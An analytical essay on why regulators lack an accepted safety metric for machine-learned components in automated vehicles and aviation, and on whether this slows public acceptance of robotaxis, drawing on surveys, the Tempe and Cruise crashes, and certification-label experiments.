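### Aviation and the EU AI Act

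Aviation has an agreed safety target for the whole aircraft. On a large airliner, any catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean less than about once in a billion flight hours. They do not derive an error rate for software from this figure, but set how rigorous the development work must be, as ISO 26262 does for cars. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach to machine learning in its *Concept Paper* (2024) on systems that assist people or work alongside them. Applicants must define the operating conditions, justify their data and show that the model works on new inputs. SAE ARP6983, a joint project of SAE International and the European body EUROCAE, is a process standard for certifying such systems. Its first edition covers only models trained on labelled data and frozen before use. Starting with narrow functions has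 made the problem easier, but aviation has no common error rate for learned components either.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and relies on harmonised standards to explain what this means in practice. The law presumes that a company following such a standard complies with the requirements it covers. The European Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management, not accuracy. Lawmakers have since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay has little direct effect on cars, because the Act applies to them mainly through future vehicle rules, in which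 the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account. But it does mean that vehicle regulators cannot yet take a definition of adequate accuracy from the Act's standards.

### Why there is still no agreed measure

The DENSO engineers attribute this to learned components' lack of specifications, since nobody can measure how well a component meets an unstated requirement. Experience with narrower tasks supports their explanation. UN Regulation No. 157 could define an avoidable motorway cut-in because a few equations describe the situation, and verifiers can settle every standard problem for small aircraft networks with a task that engineers can put into words. However, human driving has no complete specification either, and every country still runs driving tests. An examiner can assume that a learner who stops for one pedestrian will recognise another in different clothes, but the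 developer of a neural network has to prove that the network will.

Another explanation is that nobody has shown that the proposed measures predict harm. The European Commission has begun to look for ones that do. In work that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, it tested simple indicators on American recordings of human drivers, which include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, which means that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is encouraging, but cars are necessarily close together just before one runs into the other. Nobody has yet shown that a fleet of automated vehicles with fewer short gaps injures fewer people.

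Lack of validation cannot fully explain why no framework is standard yet, since the car industry accepted the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) without validation evidence. But a claim that a finished detector is good enough for the road needs more support than a rule about how rigorously to work.

ISO itself blames the pace of change, which helps explain the lack of standard measures for a model's internal parts but not the lack of common tests or statistics for whole vehicles. Researchers proposed neuron coverage in 2017 and had largely discredited it by 2020, which is less time than many standards take to write. A metric for separate pedestrian detectors may also be of little use for an end-to-end model, which has no such detector. But a test of whether a car stops for a child at a crossing can be the same for every architecture.

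A better explanation at that level is that companies keep most of their evidence confidential. To find out which measures taken before launch predict crashes, researchers would need the same figures from many companies. Outsiders can compare robotaxis with human drivers largely because American law requires reports of certain crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles set up a task force in September 2026 on exchanging information about driving scenarios. Its value will depend on whether companies share the scenarios their cars handled badly.

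People also disagree about whether regulators should judge the product or the process that created it. At the AI working group's October 2026 meeting, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through an audited management system. As GlobalAutoRegs describes it, the system would cover a company's data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. Authorities would not need special tests for AI products, and companies would not have to seek new approval for each updated model.

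The case for this is strong. An authority can run perhaps a few hundred tests of its own, far too few to find a rare failure, but it can examine how a company runs millions. Manufacturers may also optimise for a fixed test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the official emissions test, and that they ran cleanly only during it. An ADS developer could cause a milder version of this problem without intending to cheat, by training a model on the published scenarios until it did well on them and little else. And if every retrained model had to pass a new approval test, cars with a known fault might stay on the road longer while the fix awaited approval.

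Supporters of process standards can also point to aviation, where DO-178C judges software by how it was developed, not by a measured failure rate. Software developed this way has a very good safety record. But a process can miss dangerous requirements, as it did before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The flight-control software did what its requirements called for. Requirements are the least certain part of a learned component, so a well-run process gives less assurance for it than for conventional code. The July proposals on training plans also suggest a risk that audits will increasingly just check whether documents exist.

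A universal metric is premature for individual models, because no measure of a detector or network has proved suitable. The case for waiting is weaker for whole vehicles. A regulator could require every manufacturer to report the same few figures, such as injury crashes, hard braking and passes too close to a cyclist, per kilometre and in stated conditions, without setting pass marks. Companies could still design their cars and safety cases as they like.

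The preference for process also seems to be more a result of the missing evidence than a separate cause. Regulators audit organisations largely because no one can tell them, before a vehicle is launched, which test results show that it will be safe. The in-service reports under Regulation No. 185 could eventually link test results to safety, if authorities collect comparable figures and match them with what manufacturers claimed at approval. For now, measures that give early warning of harm are only one of the topics listed for the second phase of the UN's work.

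## Whether the lack of accepted quality assurance slows public acceptance

Without a proven measure of safety, assessors struggle to judge an automated driving system (ADS). Kuwajima and colleagues at DENSO thought it also affected the public. They wrote in 2018 that fatal accidents were a major obstacle to wide acceptance of systems such as automated vehicles, and that society would accept such systems only if engineers developed common quality assurance (QA) frameworks. This was their reason for doing the work, and they did not test it. The argument has three premises:

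1. Serious accidents make people less willing to accept automated vehicles.
2. Accepted QA would prevent some of these accidents, or give people good reason to believe that the remaining risk is low.
3. People and institutions become more accepting when they receive such assurance.

If all three are true, the lack of accepted quality assurance slows public acceptance. The effect could still be small if other causes of resistance are stronger.

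### Five groups that have to accept the vehicles

| Group | How they show acceptance | What they can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Riders | Book a ride or buy a car | Travel some other way |
| Other road users | Tolerate the vehicles around them | Complain, or vote for restrictions |
| Regulators | Approve the vehicles | Refuse or withdraw permission |
| Cities | License the service and cooperate with it | Object, or ban it where they have the power |
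| Insurers | Offer affordable cover | Refuse cover or raise the price |

For *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026. They asked about being near automated vehicles as well as riding in them, because people can decline to ride in a robotaxi but can't choose whether one drives past while they are cycling. About 25% would feel comfortable riding alone in an automated vehicle, 22% walking or cycling near one, and 25% driving alongside one.

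### Opinion before and after the Tempe crash

Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) compares polls of American adults taken before and after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. In mid-January 2018, two months before the crash, 36% of 2,201 adults thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers, and 33% thought they were safer. Two weeks after the crash, 50% of 2,202 adults thought they were less safe, and 27% thought they were safer. Each poll has a margin of error of two percentage points, so the change is larger than sampling error would explain.

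The Tempe crash may not explain all of it either. Five days later, a Tesla with its driver-assistance system switched on hit a motorway barrier in California, killing its driver. In the second poll, 60% of people had heard at least something about the Uber crash and 40% about the Tesla one. The Tesla had no ADS, because its driver had to supervise it, but many respondents may not have made that distinction.

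AAA, an American motoring organisation, has a longer series. It asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle:

| Survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after the Tempe crash | 73% |
| Early 2022 | 55% |
| January 2023 | 68% |
| Early 2024, after the Cruise crash | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

Korosec (2018) reported the first three figures in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*. For two polls of 1,000 people, a difference of more than about four points is unlikely to be due to chance, so the ten-point rise after Tempe is probably real. But fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017, and it rose by 13 between 2022 and 2023. Neither change followed a crash as prominent as the one in Tempe, so other influences can change opinion just as much.

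The trend also depends on whether one tracks trust or fear. In April 2018, 20% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle and 7% were unsure. In early 2024, only 9% said they would trust one and 25% were unsure. Both trust and fear therefore fell, because more drivers were undecided. Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that trust rose to 13% in 2025.

A year after the Tempe crash, Insurance Journal (2019) quoted AAA's engineering director, Greg Brannon, describing a "sustained level of fear". He thought attention to incidents, or simply fear of the unknown, might explain it. Better QA could reduce incidents, but it would do little to reassure someone who has never seen a driverless car.

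Many people were already reluctant to ride in driverless cars before one had killed a pedestrian. In May 2017, Pew Research Center found that 56% of American adults would not want to ride in one. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, interest in self-driving fell by only about three points, according to Insurance Journal's *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* (2016). The survey covered about 1,500 people, so a change that small could be due to chance.

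### Cruise: the crash and the concealment

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but also hit her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

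Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, the staff tried to play a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection interrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The DMV said, among other reasons, that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

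Cruise kept its permits for three weeks after the crash, so the collision as the company first described it was not why Cruise lost them. The timing does not show how much the dragging and the concealment each contributed, because the DMV learned about both at around the same time.

Comparisons with other companies help somewhat. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the Tempe crash, although nobody had accused Uber of hiding what happened, so a serious crash can be enough to bring a suspension. Waymo kept its permits in San Francisco throughout the Cruise affair, so the DMV was responding to Cruise and not to driverless cars in general.

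Later penalties were specifically for the concealment. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 in a settlement with federal prosecutors over a false one. The concealment does not fully explain why the business ended. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, gave the cost of expansion and growing competition as its reasons for stopping. Losing its driverless service while Waymo expanded presumably made both problems worse.

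The Cruise crash had no visible effect on national opinion. CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) reports that fear in AAA's next survey had not decreased since the previous year's spike, but it had not increased either. An annual survey could miss a brief rise in fear, or a larger one confined to San Francisco.

### Whether accepted QA would have prevented these crashes

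In both cases, a specific requirement might have prevented the harm. Uber's software needed to expect people to cross the road away from crosswalks, and Cruise's needed to check for a person under or beside the car before moving after a collision. Cruise later estimated that, without a correction, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Test driving would probably not reveal such a rare event, but engineers listing what can go wrong after a crash could think of it.

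These requirements are obvious in hindsight, but an assessor might have missed them too. No accepted framework for learned components exists, so nobody can compare accident rates with and without one. The second premise is therefore plausible but untested.

The Cruise case also suggests that a good assessment before launch is not enough to make a company's claims about the remaining risk credible. If the company controls what the authority learns after a crash, people have reason to doubt its other safety claims too. They would have less reason to doubt them if the authority had direct access to the vehicle's recorded data.

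### Experiments on labels and certificates

Researchers can test the third premise by showing a certificate to some people but not to others and comparing their answers. The clearest positive result comes from Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about imagined uses of AI. Labels significantly increased trust and willingness to use the systems, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. In the interviews, however, labels seemed better at easing concerns about personal data than concerns about how well a model performs, which are the larger worry with a driverless car.

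In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), assurance had almost no effect on how much trust people reported. About 520 people imagined handing money to an automated investment adviser. Some learned that an agency had certified it, others that engineers had mathematically verified it, and others received neither assurance. Their trust depended much more on whether the researchers then said the investment had succeeded or failed. The paper leaves open whether mathematical verification affects how people invest, even if it doesn't change the trust they report.

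The same paper reviews earlier experiments, two of which also found that labels had no effect on trust. Another suggests that labels raise trust only in products that people consider fairly untrustworthy. In a survey the paper cites, about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers said professional designations or certification were very important when choosing a financial adviser. People may therefore say they value certificates but report little extra trust when they see one.

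*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judged hypothetical situations involving cars. The label made no significant difference to these judgments, but "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and increased the kind of trust people place in other people. Because both labels are favourable, the experiment doesn't show how a label compares with no label.

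Who provides the assurance may also matter. *Building Trust in Intelligent Automation* distinguishes five sources of protection for users of automated vehicles: technical, provider, legal, certifier and social. People may care more about whether the law guarantees them compensation than about a certificate. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a set of interviews about AI labels, one participant wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label".

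A general certificate may also give passengers too little information about the ride they are about to take. US DOT's *Prioritize Reliability and Safety in Design to Foster Situation Trust* (2026) summarises a German survey on automated taxis, in which trust in the technology in a particular situation had the most influence on people's willingness to risk using one. For example, someone waiting in heavy rain at night may want to know how the car performs in those conditions.

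Support for safety rules is strong when pollsters ask about it directly. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that 61% of 2,023 adults polled in March 2026 said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about driverless vehicles. The group commissioned the poll and campaigns for such requirements. People's predictions of how they would feel are also weaker evidence than changes in their behavior.

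An operator opening in a new city could test this by telling a random half of the people who download its app about an independent audit, then counting how many in each half take a ride. With 4,000 people in each group, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share who ride. Companies routinely test advertising this way, and publishing the result would reveal no trade secrets about the car.

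### Fleets that grew without global rules

Private robotaxi fleets in the United States and China more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in more than two dozen large cities, according to the International Energy Agency, as reported in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*. The UN did not approve its two regulations until June 2026, so fleets can grow to this size without a common framework.

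In Texas, a service may need little official assurance to operate. A 2025 law requires operators to have state authorisation, but FOX 7 Austin's *Poll* explains that they can certify themselves by stating in writing that their vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe state after a failure. Waymo serves four large Texas cities on this basis.

London's transport authority licensed robotaxi services in August 2026, according to Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. At the time, the government was still consulting on the safety principles that British law requires. In a YouGov poll of eight countries cited in the same article, 73% of British respondents said they would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car, the highest share in the poll, compared with 44% in Singapore.

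A driverless car service can grow even if most people would be uncomfortable using it. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. It found that 71% would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7% would be extremely or very comfortable. In a city with a million adults, 7% is 70,000 people. If each took two rides a week, they would take 20,000 rides a day, enough to keep 1,000 cars busy at 20 trips each.

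We can therefore infer little from fleet growth about acceptance by the other 93%. It also doesn't show how fast fleets would have grown with an accepted QA framework. Although the doubling is strong evidence that fleets can grow without one, it is only weak evidence that the lack of one doesn't slow growth.

### Other reasons for resistance

The largest difference in the recent surveys is between people who have ridden in a driverless car and people who haven't. Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. In the Pew survey, 40% of riders were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of non-riders.

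Some of this difference must come from self-selection, because people who already trust the technology are more likely to try it. Riders are also younger, richer and better educated on average. But Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83% of robotaxi riders surveyed by Cox Automotive, an American car-industry company, said the ride improved their opinion. Studies that measure the same people before and after a ride provide better evidence. Xu and colleagues (2018), in *What Drives People to Accept Automated Vehicles?*, took 300 students for a ride in an automated car and found that their trust increased.

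The Cox survey calls for some caution because its respondents may be unusually familiar with robotaxis. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that the survey found 55% of Americans were open to using robotaxis and 18% had used one, while the other two national surveys put usage at 5% and 7%. Wording may explain the gap between those two. Pew Research Center asked, "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", and someone who had done so once might answer no.

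If experience is the main cause of acceptance, QA could still matter indirectly. People can't take a first ride until a regulator allows the service to open, and a regulator may want assurance that riders never ask about. But availability alone does not lead many people to ride. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) found that only 5% of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, had recently used a driverless ride service.

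People also worry about job losses, which no safety measure addresses. KPBS (2026) reports that around 85% of 4,631 American adults expected driverless cars to cause job losses, and more than 62% would probably or definitely not want to ride in one. These answers date from late 2021, according to HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars*. At least 23% of respondents expected job losses without ruling out a ride (85 − 62 = 23), so the concern doesn't always keep people out of the cars. It may have more effect through unions and elections. In Britain, more than 60% expected a negative effect on jobs, and the GMB union has called for a transition fund for taxi drivers.

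Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents also wanted to be able to take control if something went wrong, and riders wanted this as much as non-riders did. Passengers cannot take control of a robotaxi without a steering wheel, however good the evidence for its safety.

Distrust of the companies is harder to separate from QA. In *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* (2024), 41 participants explained why they were reluctant to use automated vehicles. Their most common concern was whether the vehicle would perform safely and reliably, but some distrusted the manufacturers or feared they would release under-tested software. An independent audit could ease that last fear if people trust the auditor.

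In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid driverless service in San Francisco, even though the city's firefighters had complained that the cars blocked fire engines. The city had little legal power to stop the expansion. A framework that measured only crashes would not have covered the firefighters' complaints.

### What institutions ask for

UN News reports that UNECE, the UN body that hosts the vehicle regulations forum, expects the new rules to bring "clarity for manufacturers, confidence for consumers". The claim about manufacturers is better supported. They had feared that differing national rules would keep a vehicle developed for one market out of others, and the secretary of the responsible UN working party told the news agency AFP that a few manufacturers were "already in the starting blocks". UNECE gives no comparable evidence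 about consumers in its statements.

American state officials want more than the UN rules require. In its comments on the draft (AAMVA, 2026), the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members license drivers and register vehicles, asked the federal regulator to require independent review of safety cases, along with public summaries that leave out confidential business information. It also proposed an international database of incidents and software updates. The association predicts, but has not shown, that transparent, central data will "establish trust". Still, these officials help decide whether vehicles may operate, so their request is direct evidence of what would reassure them.

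European approval authorities still need a way to audit how companies train their models. Britain and Germany gave this as their reason for setting up the UN working group on AI. An authority that cannot audit training may delay an approval, demand extra tests or rely on the company's own judgment. Only the first two slow deployment, and nobody has published figures on how often each happens.

Insurers want to know who or what was driving when a crash happened. *Defining Safe Automated Driving* (Thatcham Research and the Association of British Insurers, 2019) includes access to data showing this among its conditions. Once a company has driven enough miles, an insurer can set prices from its claims, as Waymo's work with Swiss Re suggests. A new company has no such record, so accepted QA would probably help it more than it would help Waymo. In Texas, a company with enough money can insure itself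 and does not need an insurer's agreement.

Recent restrictions have followed observed failures. California's freeway ban on Waymo, for example, came after cars entered closed lanes. An accepted measure might have revealed the problem earlier, but the state did not give the lack of one as its reason.

### Which links hold

The evidence shows that a prominent crash can lower public confidence for at least a few weeks and cause the company involved to lose its permission to operate. It does not show that crashes reduce the number of people who ride, or that one crash lowers confidence for years.

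Little evidence links quality assurance to acceptance among riders. Experiments on AI labels have had mixed results, and the one about cars compared two labels instead of testing certification. There is better evidence that experience as a passenger increases acceptance, although surveys exaggerate the effect because passengers are self-selected.

The argument is more plausible for regulators and manufacturers. Authorities have said they lack the means to audit learned systems, and manufacturers want one set of evidence that many countries will accept. The lack of an accepted framework probably delays some approvals and raises the cost of entering new markets. People would then have fewer chances to try the vehicles, which may slow public acceptance more than the absence of a certificate does.
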